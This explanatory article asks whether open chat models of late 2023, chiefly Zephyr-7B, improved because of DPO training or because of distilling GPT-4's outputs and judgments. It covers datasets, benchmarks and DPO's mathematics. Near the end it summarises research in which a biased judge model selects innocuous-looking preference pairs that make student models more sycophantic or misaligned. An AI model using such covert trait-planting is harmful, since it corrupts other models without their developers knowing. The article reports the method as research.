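# Did open chat models improve through DPO or by distilling GPT-4?

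## How were the open chat models of late 2023 made?

An open chat model is a conversational language model whose trained weights anyone may download. In October 2023, a team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts such models, released Zephyr-7B, which had 7 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns). It outscored Meta's Llama-2-Chat-70B, a model ten times its size, on MT-Bench, a popular test of conversation. The Zephyr team used no human feedback, whereas Meta had tuned its model on a large amount of it.

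The Zephyr team used two fairly new methods at once. It trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), an algorithm then five months old, on answers that other language models had written and OpenAI's GPT-4 had scored. The improvement may therefore have come from DPO or from distillation, the practice of training a student model on a stronger model's output. Two other possible explanations are less flattering. Zephyr started from an unusually good small model, Mistral 7B, and GPT-4 graded the tests on which Zephyr did so well.

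### From a base model to a chat model

Every chat model starts as a base model, which has only learned to predict what comes next in a huge body of text. Given a question, a base model may answer it or may continue with a list of similar questions, since web pages contain both. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) fixes most of this. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model further to make similar answers more likely. SFT can only train the model to imitate these examples, and doesn't show it which answers are bad.

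Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer marked chosen and the other rejected. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists sources of these preference pairs, including paid annotators, other language models, and votes on forums such as Reddit.

The older way of using the pairs has two stages. Developers first train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, until chosen answers get higher numbers than rejected ones. Then the chat model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the chat model toward higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began. DPO uses neither a reward model nor new answers. It trains the chat model directly on the stored pairs, widening the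 gap in probability between the chosen answer and the rejected one. This takes much less computation and is easier to run, but the model learns only from answers collected beforehand, often from entirely different models.

Distillation concerns where the training data comes from, not how the algorithm uses it. A student model can copy a stronger model's answers through SFT, which is imitation in the narrow sense, or it can learn from a stronger model's judgments of answers that other models wrote. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) calls its method "distilled direct preference optimization" and has the word "distillation" in its title. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) likewise classes training on UltraFeedback, Zephyr's preference data, as distillation from more capable models rather than learning from human feedback. Zephyr was therefore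 both a DPO model and a distilled model, so choosing one label would not explain its gains. The useful question is which of the two, DPO or the distilled data, the team could have replaced with an ordinary alternative without losing those gains.

Two benchmarks supplied most of the evidence at the time. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn conversations, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *MT-Bench* page. Tunstall and colleagues give the figure as 160 questions, presumably by counting each turn separately. The prompts cover eight areas, including writing, roleplay, math and coding. The model answers an opening question and then a fixed follow-up, GPT-4 rates each answer from 1 to 10, and the final score is the mean. AlpacaEval has 805 single-turn instructions. For each one, GPT-4 compares the new model's answer with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the score is the percentage of comparisons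 the new model wins.

### The year 2023, in order

In March 2023, researchers at Stanford released Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA that they had fine-tuned on answers from an OpenAI model. Vicuna, released the same month, was fine-tuned on conversations with ChatGPT that people had posted to a site called ShareGPT. Both projects used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to imitate OpenAI's models and did no further training after it.

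In May 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published the DPO algorithm, and Ning Ding and colleagues published UltraChat, a very large set of synthetic dialogues. Meta released Llama 2 and its chat versions in July. No well-known chat model had yet been trained with DPO.

The remaining components were released close together in the autumn. The French start-up Mistral AI released Mistral 7B, which Tunstall and colleagues considered the best base model of its size and as good as a 34-billion-parameter LLaMA on many tests. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a preference dataset far larger and more varied than those most open developers had been able to use. Tunstall and colleagues made Zephyr by training Mistral 7B with SFT on UltraChat, then with DPO on UltraFeedback.

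In November the Allen Institute for AI followed with Tülu 2. In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied Zephyr's DPO settings to Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. To their surprise, the settings worked on these models too. AlpacaEval scores rose by 11.2, 10.6 and 8.5 points respectively, while scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of factual knowledge, changed by half a point or less.

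The timing is only weak evidence that the data and the base model mattered most. DPO was public from May, and the models that made it well known appeared only once UltraFeedback and Mistral 7B were available. But five months is also a normal delay between an algorithm's publication and the first polished model that uses it.

### Zephyr's first stage: dialogues from GPT-3.5-Turbo

UltraChat contains 1.47 million dialogues across 30 topics and 20 types of text material. GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was considerably weaker than GPT-4, wrote the dialogues.

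Tunstall and colleagues first trained on the whole dataset, but the resulting model got capital letters wrong and opened its answers with disclaimers about having no personal experiences, even when asked how to clean a car. They corrected the capitalization, which was faulty in about 5% of the data, and filtered out the disclaimers and other unhelpful answers, leaving about 200,000 dialogues. They then trained for one pass over these dialogues to produce the SFT model that the DPO stage started from.

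The filters removed seven out of eight dialogues. No person labeled any answers, but human judgment still shaped the data through the choice of filters.

### Zephyr's second stage: answers from many models, scores from GPT-4

Cui and colleagues built UltraFeedback from 63,967 prompts in six public collections. They took 20,000 from ShareGPT, 10,000 each from UltraChat and Evol-Instruct, a set of instructions that a language model had made more complicated, and the rest from FLAN, FalseQA and TruthfulQA. For each prompt, they picked four models at random from a pool of 17 and had each write an answer. To vary the answers further, they gave each model a random principle to follow, such as honesty or helpfulness.

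Cui and colleagues deliberately chose a pool of models that ranged from GPT-4 down to ones that could barely hold a conversation. They also included models of different sizes from the same family, so that a given writing style would sometimes belong to a good answer and sometimes to a poor one. The scores below come from the 2024 paper by Ivison and colleagues and are the averages GPT-4 gave each model's answers, on a scale from 1 to 5.

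| Part of the pool | Models and GPT-4's mean score |
|---|---|
| Commercial | GPT-4 (4.50), GPT-3.5-Turbo (4.48), Bard (4.12) |
| LLaMA family | WizardLM at 70B, 13B and 7B (4.14, 3.91 and 3.44); Llama-2-Chat at 70B, 13B and 7B (3.91, 3.78 and 3.39); UltraLM at 65B and 13B (3.69 and 3.63); Vicuna-33B (3.95); Alpaca-7B (2.97) |
| Other open models | MPT-30B-Chat (3.92), StarChat (3.13), Pythia-12B (2.60), Falcon-40B-Instruct (2.57) |

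GPT-4 then rated each answer on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with all four answers to a prompt presented together. It followed a written scale for each criterion and gave a reason for every rating. In a separate step, it was given one answer at a time and wrote a critique and an overall score for each.

To turn this into preference pairs, Tunstall and colleagues took the highest-scoring answer as chosen and picked one of the other three at random as rejected. They did this instead of always rejecting the worst answer because it gave more variety and made the task harder.

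GPT-4 probably wrote between 6% and 24% of the chosen answers. If the four models for each prompt were drawn evenly from the 17, GPT-4 answered about 24% of the prompts, so it wrote at most that share of the chosen answers, or about 15,000. The true share must be lower, since GPT-4's answer surely wasn't chosen every time. If all 17 models had been equally good, each would have written about 6%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *UltraFeedback* page gives GPT-4 a mean rating of 4.498, barely above GPT-3.5-Turbo's 4.483, and GPT-4 produced these ratings, including those of its own answers.

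By the same arithmetic, at least one of OpenAI's two models was in the draw for about 43% of prompts, so at least 57% of the chosen answers came from other models. But seven of those fifteen other models (the WizardLM, Vicuna, Alpaca and UltraLM models) had themselves been trained on the output of stronger models. When Zephyr learned from a chosen Vicuna answer, for example, it was partly learning from ChatGPT indirectly.

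### How good were the labels?

Tunstall and colleagues describe the chosen answer as the one with the highest mean score. But Argilla, a company that makes data-labeling tools, looked through the pairs and concluded that the Zephyr data had used the overall score from GPT-4's critiques instead. Some of those scores were plainly wrong, and an answer could receive both a scathing critique and a 10 out of 10. Argilla traced the problem to about 2,000 examples.

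Argilla then rebuilt the pairs from the mean of the four ratings, which changed the chosen answer in about half of all cases. With the new pairs and otherwise the same recipe, it trained a sister model, Notus-7B, which scored 7.30 on MT-Bench and 91.42 on AlpacaEval, against 7.34 and 90.60 for Zephyr. The scores differed little, most likely because many of the changes replaced one good answer with another about as good. Whatever the reason, the benchmark results did not depend on GPT-4's exact choice of winner.

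In other checks, too, the labels were informative but noisy. Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs of answers drawn from UltraFeedback and three test sets. GPT-4 agreed with each student about 60% of the time, while the students agreed with each other only 55% to 58% of the time. Guessing would give 33%, because ties counted as a third option. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran a separate reward model over UltraFeedback and three similar datasets, and it ranked the chosen answer higher in 70–80% of pairs. The reward model's training data included UltraFeedback, so this figure may overstate the quality of that dataset's labels.

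*Helpful or Safe?* reports that on 500 random pairs, two general-purpose reward models agreed with GPT-4's labels 73.0% and 74.6% of the time, but a scorer trained to rate safety agreed only 45.2% of the time, slightly below chance. GPT-4's labels in this dataset reflect helpfulness. A student trained on them learned to be helpful in roughly GPT-4's sense, and mostly learned to favor helpfulness where it conflicted with safety. Tunstall and colleagues say the same of their own model, which they trained without addressing safety.

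### The final step and the headline scores

The DPO stage was short. Tunstall and colleagues ran three passes over the pairs with a very low learning rate, and a typical training run took two to four hours on 16 Nvidia A100 chips. After the first pass, the model distinguished the chosen response from the rejected one in almost all of its training pairs. That normally signals overfitting, but the benchmark scores unexpectedly kept improving with further passes.

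Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, above the larger Llama-2-Chat-70B at 6.86 but below GPT-3.5-Turbo at 7.94. On AlpacaEval, Zephyr scored 90.60, slightly above GPT-3.5-Turbo at 89.37 but below Llama-2-Chat-70B at 92.66. Tunstall and colleagues put the AlpacaEval gap between Zephyr and Llama-2-Chat-70B within two standard deviations. GPT-4 scored higher than all three on both benchmarks.

So "matched a model ten times its size" fairly summarizes those two tests as they stood in October 2023, but it needs some qualification beyond them.

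Zephyr originally scored two points below Llama-2-Chat-70B on AlpacaEval, but AlpacaEval did not at that time fix which version of GPT-4 did the grading. When the Tülu 2 team scored both models with one fixed version, the gap was eight points, with Zephyr at 86.3 and Llama-2-Chat-70B at 94.5.

Tests with right and wrong answers show that training did not give Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, the arithmetic or knowledge of the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, Ivison and colleagues measured 28.0% for Zephyr, 59.0% for Llama-2-Chat-70B, and 76.0% or slightly more for two versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo. On MMLU, which tests knowledge, the Zephyr team reported 61.44 for Zephyr and 69.83 for the large Llama. Zephyr did beat it on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, but that result is weak evidence because UltraFeedback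 contains prompts from TruthfulQA.

The comparison also can't isolate a cause, because Zephyr and Llama-2-Chat-70B differ in base model, size, who wrote the example answers, who judged them, and algorithm. In the Zephyr paper's results, Mistral-Instruct, which Mistral AI made from the same base model as Zephyr with SFT alone, scored 6.84 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.86 for Llama-2-Chat-70B. A small model could therefore already nearly match the large one on this test without DPO or UltraFeedback, and Zephyr's contribution was the further half point.

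### Other models of the time

Other developers combined the same ingredients in different ways. The table compares Zephyr with four of their models and with Llama-2-Chat. "Teacher" means the people or models that wrote the answers for SFT, and "judge" means the people or models that decided which answers were better.

| Model | Base model | Teacher | Judge | Algorithm after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
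| Zephyr-7B | Mistral 7B | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4 | DPO |
| Notus-7B | Mistral 7B | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4 | DPO |
| Tülu 2+DPO 70B | Llama 2 | ChatGPT, GPT-4 and people | GPT-4 | DPO |
| UltraLM-13B-PPO | LLaMA | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4 and people | PPO |
| Vicuna-33B | LLaMA | ChatGPT | none | none |
| Llama-2-Chat-70B | Llama 2 | mainly people | people | reinforcement learning |

The Tülu 2 row combines several kinds of data. Its 326,154 SFT examples included about 114,000 from ShareGPT, 50,000 that were definitely written by GPT-4, about 100,000 from FLAN, an older collection of language tasks, and a few thousand human conversations. Overall, its teacher was probably somewhat stronger than Zephyr's, and much less uniform.

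Cui and colleagues made UltraLM-13B-PPO to demonstrate their UltraFeedback dataset, and they used PPO rather than DPO. They first trained a reward model on GPT-4's ratings together with three older preference datasets. On three benchmarks graded by GPT-4, PPO raised the average win rate from 52.9% to 69.7%. Preference data that came largely from GPT-4 could therefore produce a large improvement with the older algorithm too, though this result doesn't show whether DPO would have done better or worse from the same starting point.

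Xwin-LM and Starling-7B also appeared often on the leaderboards of late 2023. Xwin-LM used PPO on distilled preferences, and its 70-billion-parameter version scored 95.57 on AlpacaEval, slightly above GPT-4. Starling-7B used a different reinforcement-learning method and scored 8.09 on MT-Bench in a comparison published by Argilla, well above Zephyr. The top models therefore did not all use DPO. The case for distillation starts from the fact that these models were all trained on data from stronger models. This isn't proof, because nearly all developers used such data by then, including those whose models did badly. MPT-Chat, a distilled 7-billion-parameter model from earlier in the year, scored only 5.42 on MT-Bench.

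### Teacher, judge and grader

A model such as GPT-4 can enter a project like Zephyr at three points, and arguments about distillation often run them together.

A **teacher** model writes text that the student learns to reproduce. GPT-3.5-Turbo was the teacher throughout Zephyr's SFT stage. In the DPO stage, the teachers were all 17 models in the UltraFeedback pool, including GPT-4. The student picks up a teacher's vocabulary, layout, typical length, facts, habits of reasoning and errors.

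As a **judge**, GPT-4 decides which of the collected answers is better, and it was the only judge for Zephyr. Picking the best of four answers conveys at most two bits of information, so the choices behind Zephyr's pairs, which covered 64,000 prompts, would fit in about 16 kilobytes. They still matter, because the student learns from them which of several ways of answering to prefer, whereas it learns only one way from a teacher's 200,000 dialogues. A consistent preference over tens of thousands of cases can change a model's behavior a lot. But the student cannot have got much new knowledge from GPT-4's verdicts themselves, so it either got its knowledge from the answers or had it already.

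As a **grader**, GPT-4 scores the finished student, as it did for both MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. Grading doesn't change the student, but it can make the student look better than it is. For Zephyr, GPT-4 was both judge and grader, so the team had in effect trained the student on the grader's preferences. Tunstall and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their study, since GPT-4 was known to favor models distilled from it.

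The base model is a separate matter again, and a strong one raises the score of any recipe on top of it.

### What each explanation predicts

If the models improved because of the DPO algorithm, DPO should beat SFT on the same data. A natural test is to train one copy of a model by SFT on the chosen answers in UltraFeedback, train another by DPO on the pairs, and compare the two. Both copies are trained on the same prompts and good answers, but the DPO copy is also trained on the rejected answers, which gives it more of GPT-4's judgment. The comparison is therefore slightly uneven, but if SFT does just as well, the algorithm contributed little.

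DPO should also help without GPT-4. People or a weaker model could label the pairs, or the developers could use on-policy data, meaning answers sampled from the model they are training. If DPO can extract something useful from comparisons, it should be able to do so from these as well.

If PPO gets the same gains from the same preference pairs, then the gains are due to preference training in general, not DPO in particular. DPO would still have mattered a lot in practice, because it made preference training feasible for a small team with a few hours on 16 chips, but the resulting models would be no better than ones trained with PPO.

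If the improvement came from distillation, gains should follow the strength of the teacher and the judge, and shrink when weaker ones replace them. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) applies this idea to the standard recipe, in which GPT-3.5 writes the SFT answers and GPT-4 judges the preference pairs. The student therefore has no contact with the stronger model until the preference stage, so any improvement at that stage might come from the change of model rather than the change of algorithm. If so, most of the apparent gain from the preference stage should disappear when GPT-4 also writes the SFT answers.

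A student model that only copies its teacher should end up weaker than the teacher. Distillation alone would therefore not explain a student that reliably beat its teacher on tests with checkable answers.

The two rival explanations lead to simpler predictions. If the base model was responsible, the same recipe on an older base should give a much worse chat model, and a plain SFT model on the new base should already come close to the best-known chat models. Mistral-Instruct's score of 6.84 supports this explanation. If the grader was responsible, the gains should fade when people do the grading or when the test has a definite right answer. Zephyr's 28% on GSM8K seems to support this second explanation, but only weakly, since no one had claimed that preference training on general chat would teach arithmetic.

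These predictions are compatible with each other, and if both main explanations pass, the credit is hard to divide. DPO might be very good at learning from GPT-4's judgments but mediocre at learning from noisier ones. Removing either DPO or GPT-4's judgments would then lose most of the gain, so it wouldn't make sense to attribute 60% of it to one and 40% to the other.

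## What does DPO learn from a pair of answers?

DPO learns from the difference between the two answers in a preference pair, measured against a frozen copy of the model from before training. Whether the open models' gains count as distillation depends partly on what the model learns from this comparison, much of which can be worked out from DPO's mathematics.

### From a reward to a loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the objective that reinforcement learning already used. Suppose a reward function $r(x,y)$ gives every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number, higher for better answers. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives that answer. The aim is to find the model that maximizes

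$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own answers. It is zero when the two models match and grows as they separate, and $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence. Without the penalty, the best strategy would be to give only the highest-reward answer, even if the reward function had overrated it.

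This problem has an exact solution, which was known before DPO:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies one answer's odds against another by $e$, about 2.7. The constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it requires summing over every possible answer to the prompt, which is infeasible, so the formula was of little direct use.

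Rafailov and colleagues solved the same equation for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In this view, a language model already contains a reward function. An answer's reward is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

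The last ingredient connects rewards to preferences. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, puts the probability that a judge picks answer $y_w$ (the winner) over $y_l$ (the loser) at $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. Here $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into a probability: 0 becomes 0.5, and 2 becomes 0.88. Only the difference in rewards matters, and both answers have the same prompt, so the impossible term $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the DPO loss, which training lowers on average over all pairs:

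$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

DPO's loss is the usual loss for training a reward model, with the language model in the reward model's place. *Lecture 6* of the RLHF Book, an online textbook on training with feedback, implements it in a few lines of code. The code needs only four numbers per pair, the log-probabilities of both answers under the model being trained and under the reference model.

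DPO and perfectly executed reinforcement learning produce the same model if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, data is unlimited, and the network is flexible enough. Real projects meet none of these conditions, so we need experiments to find out whether DPO or PPO works better in practice.

Zephyr also departed from the recipe in the source of its answers. Rafailov and colleagues intended both answers in a pair to come from the reference model. Where that model isn't available, they first fine-tune a reference on the chosen answers to reduce the mismatch between the reference and the data. Zephyr's pairs came from 17 other models, and its reference had trained on UltraChat rather than on the chosen answers.

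### What one training step does

Training moves the network's parameters against the gradient of the loss, which for one pair is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma\left(\hat r_l - \hat r_w\right)\left[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\right]$$

where $\hat r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the reward implied by the model's current probabilities. The bracket contains a push up on the chosen answer and a push down on the rejected one. The factor in front, $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$, sets the strength of both. It equals one half before training, approaches 1 if the model has moved toward the wrong answer, and shrinks toward 0 once the chosen answer is well ahead. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the model still gets wrong. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

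SFT on the chosen answer uses only the gradient $-\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x)$, with a weight of 1 for every example. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits the DPO gradient into a weighted version of this SFT gradient and a term that pushes down the probability of the rejected answer.

DPO's push against the rejected answer matters most for what the two answers share. Suppose both open with "Certainly!" and use a numbered list, but only the chosen one gets the date of a battle right. SFT on the chosen answer reinforces all three features. In DPO, the opposing pushes cancel exactly for the greeting and roughly for the list, so most of the remaining update concerns the date and anything else that differs.

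### One pair in numbers

A language model computes the probability of an answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so the answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. A total of −120 is ordinary for a long answer. The table shows an example pair with $\beta = 0.1$ and reference log-probabilities of −120 for the chosen answer and −110 for the rejected one. It gives values for the model at the start and in two states it might reach through training. The last column is the SFT loss on the chosen answer, which is its log-probability with the sign reversed.

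| | Chosen | Rejected | $\beta$ × (change in chosen − change in rejected) | DPO loss | Gradient weight | SFT loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −120 | −110 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 120 |
| Outcome A | −118 | −130 | 0.1 × (2 + 20) = 2.2 | 0.105 | 0.10 | 118 |
| Outcome B | −125 | −150 | 0.1 × (−5 + 40) = 3.5 | 0.030 | 0.03 | 125 |

The loss starts at $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$ for every pair and every model, because the model being trained is still identical to the reference model. The loss depends only on changes from the reference model, so it doesn't matter that the reference model gives the rejected answer about 22,000 times ($e^{10}$) the probability of the chosen one. A small step that moved the chosen answer's log-probability to −119 and the rejected answer's to −112 would cut the loss to 0.554, but the rejected answer would still be about 1,100 times likelier.

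Outcome B has a lower DPO loss than A because the rejected answer's probability fell much further, even though the chosen answer became about 150 times less likely than it was at the start. Under the SFT loss, B would be worse than leaving the model unchanged. The probability taken from both answers must have gone to other answers, and the DPO loss does not directly constrain which ones.

### Chosen answers often become less likely

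Outcome B resembles what happened to Zephyr. The training log on Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-beta* page tracks pairs held out from training. Over three passes through the training data, the average log-probability of the chosen answers in these pairs fell from about −254 to −299, and that of the rejected answers fell from about −257 to −340. For a chosen answer of, say, 300 tokens, a drop of 45 makes each token about 14% less likely.

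The chosen answers lost only about 5 points in the first pass and the remaining 40 in the next two, during which Tunstall and colleagues saw benchmark scores continue to rise. The loss on the held-out pairs also rose, from 0.53 after one pass to 0.75 at the end. That is worse than the 0.693 of a model with no DPO training, even though Zephyr still ranked 78% of those pairs correctly. The loss was high because it grows with the margin of each mistake, so a pair ranked in the wrong order by 4 units has a loss of about 4. With labels as noisy as UltraFeedback's, some such mistakes were unavoidable. Measured by its DPO loss, Zephyr became worse at predicting GPT-4's verdicts, even as GPT-4 graded it higher as a chat model.

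The same pattern appears in much smaller models. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs for 1,000 passes. The log-likelihood of the chosen answers fell from −247 to −308, and that of the rejected answers fell from −259 to −437. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out that the loss controls the margin between the two answers but not their absolute likelihoods.

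That explains why the likelihood of the chosen answers can fall, but not why it so often does. One argument, which *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarizes from earlier work, rests on the KL divergence. If the chosen answers are samples from the reference model, that model already fits them as well as any model can on average, so any change to its probabilities makes them less likely on average. The argument is exact only for such samples. Zephyr's chosen answers came from other models, so training could have made them more likely, but their likelihood still fell.

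*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) identifies a cause in DPO's derivation. The DPO loss also follows from a different objective, one that penalizes departures from the reference model only on answers that appear in the data. When the data contain two answers per prompt, some answer outside the data very likely has a reward at least as high as both. In that case, the best model under this objective gives each of the two answers, including the chosen one, at most $1/e$ (37%) of its probability under the reference model. Developers can't tell from a low DPO loss whether they have this model or the one they want.

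In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied where the lost probability goes, using the simplified case of a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but it shifted mostly to other spellings of "yes", which is harmless. But when they trained OLMo-1B, a smaller open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose sharply.

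Their explanation is that the network represents words as vectors, and training on a pair moves the model along the chosen vector minus the rejected one. "No" and "Never" share the component that makes them negative, so the subtraction removes it, and the remaining vector can point toward an unrelated or even opposite word. For longer answers, Razin and colleagues scored how similar the network's internal representations of two answers are. On UltraFeedback, training on the most similar pairs severely lowered the likelihood of the chosen answers, while training on the least similar pairs raised it.

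DPO can weaken the behavior it is meant to teach. Razin and colleagues sampled pairs of answers to unsafe prompts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used DPO to train it to refuse. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For most of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so the training lowered the probability of one refusal to favor another. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers prevented the drop.

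In general chat training, they expect the effect to be mostly harmless, given how well models such as Zephyr and Tülu 2 turned out. *Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) links the fall in probability to a useful kind of learning. Preferences about general helpfulness favor a very wide range of answers, so learning them spreads probability out and leaves less for any particular text. In the paper's experiments, this kind of learning went with better instruction-following, while factual question answering benefited from narrower updates.

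Too large a fall in the chosen answers' probability is still harmful. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts. Of the chosen answers that became less likely in the first pass, 99.63% became even less likely in each of the next three. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's 51.8% of the time after one pass, but 34.7% after four. They used $\beta = 0.01$, a tenth of Zephyr's value, which penalizes drift from the reference model much less and may be why extra passes hurt their model and helped Zephyr.

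The fall is evidence against the simplest distillation explanation for Zephyr, that it was learning to reproduce the chosen answers. That should have made similar held-out answers more likely. Zephyr may well have picked up the chosen answers' style or structure, but DPO did not bring it closer to their actual text.

### Where the training leads

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, worked out which model minimizes the loss. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of chosen answers to a prompt and $\pi_l$ that of rejected ones. Then

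$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If chosen and rejected answers are drawn independently from their two distributions, a pair with answer $a$ chosen and answer $b$ rejected appears with probability $\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$, and the reverse pair appears with probability $\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)$. The loss is lowest when the model's implied odds for $a$ over $b$ equal the ratio of these two probabilities. Matching the odds for every two answers at once gives the formula.

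Suppose answers to a prompt are curt, adequate or thorough. The reference model's answers and the rejected answers have the same mix of the three, and the chosen answers are more often thorough.

| Kind of answer | Reference and rejected | Chosen | DPO, $\beta = 1$ | DPO, $\beta = 0.5$ | DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curt | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.05 | under 0.001 |
| Adequate | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.18 | under 0.001 |
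| Thorough | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.77 | over 0.999 |

With $\beta = 1$, the reference and rejected probabilities cancel and DPO reproduces the chosen distribution exactly, so it has the same optimum as SFT on the chosen answers. With $\beta = 0.5$, the ratios 0.4, 1 and 2.5 are squared, and the model gives thorough answers 77% of the time, although only half of the chosen answers were thorough. It exaggerates what distinguishes the chosen answers from the rejected ones. At Zephyr's $\beta$ of 0.1, the exponent is 10 and almost all answers would be thorough.

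Zephyr didn't go nearly that far because its training didn't meet the result's assumptions. The result requires independent draws, full knowledge of both distributions, and training that reaches the lowest possible loss, though it doesn't require the Bradley–Terry model. UltraFeedback gave Zephyr a single pair per prompt, and the rejected answer had to be one that scored lower than the chosen one, so the draws weren't independent, which matters a great deal. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) allows arbitrary preferences between answers and finds that DPO's optimum then generally has no explicit formula. If a judge always ranks $a$ above $b$, the data never contain the reverse pair, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows without limit. In practice, the low learning rate and the small number of passes determine where the model stops. The formula is therefore best read as the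 direction in which DPO moves the model.

Pan and colleagues also prove that DPO can't raise the probability of a good answer that is missing from the data. They assume that each answer's probability can be adjusted separately, but in a real network, answers share parameters. Razin and colleagues saw the probability of "Yes" rise after training on a comparison between "No" and "Never". Chat models depend on shared parameters because almost every prompt a user types is missing from the training data.

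Pan and colleagues show that DPO comes close to imitation when the chosen answers stay fixed, the rejected ones are sampled from the current model, and $\beta$ is small. The gradient is then roughly that of SFT on the chosen answers plus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Lowering the probability of the model's own random samples has no effect on average, because each answer is pushed down in proportion to how often the model produces it.

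Won and colleagues study the opposite case, where the chosen answers come from the reference model itself, and ask what the rejected answers should look like. If the rejected answers are worse in just the right way, DPO reaches a target better than anything in the data. This is consistent with Pan and colleagues' formula, in which all the improvement comes from the contrast with $\pi_l$ when $\pi_w$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Later work on the "delta learning hypothesis" tests whether real models can improve this way.

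### Judgments as a channel of distillation

According to Pan and colleagues' formula, DPO behaves like reinforcement learning with the reward $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$, which is high for text more typical of chosen answers than of rejected ones. GPT-4 decided which UltraFeedback answers were chosen, so its judgments defined Zephyr's reward. GPT-4 also tended to score the stronger models in the pool higher, so their writing is overrepresented among the chosen answers. The pairs don't record which model wrote each answer, but DPO still rewarded Zephyr partly for resembling stronger models, so DPO on pairs judged by GPT-4 is itself a form of distillation.

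A judge can pass traits to a student model even when it writes none of the training text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) builds on a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues in which a model with a biasing instruction selects pairs from an existing preference dataset. The selected pairs look unrelated to the instruction, but compared with DPO on a random selection, DPO on them made every student model tested more sycophantic or more misaligned, depending on the instruction. This worked even when the student and selector were different models. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a related effect with reinforcement learning: a judge instructed to love elephants passed on some of that preference through its scores alone. Both experiments were designed to plant a trait, so they don't measure how much Zephyr absorbed from GPT-4. They do show that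 a student can learn more from a judge than the quality ranking the judge was supposed to provide.

The student can learn from a judgment which features make an answer worse, which it can't learn from a good example alone. The judge can also assess answers it would never have written, including the student's own mistakes if they are in the data. Because training moves the student toward the features of chosen answers and away from those of rejected ones, it can take the student beyond the chosen answers, for better or worse. If GPT-4 slightly overvalues length, for example, a student pushed too far in that direction will be more long-winded than the chosen answers.

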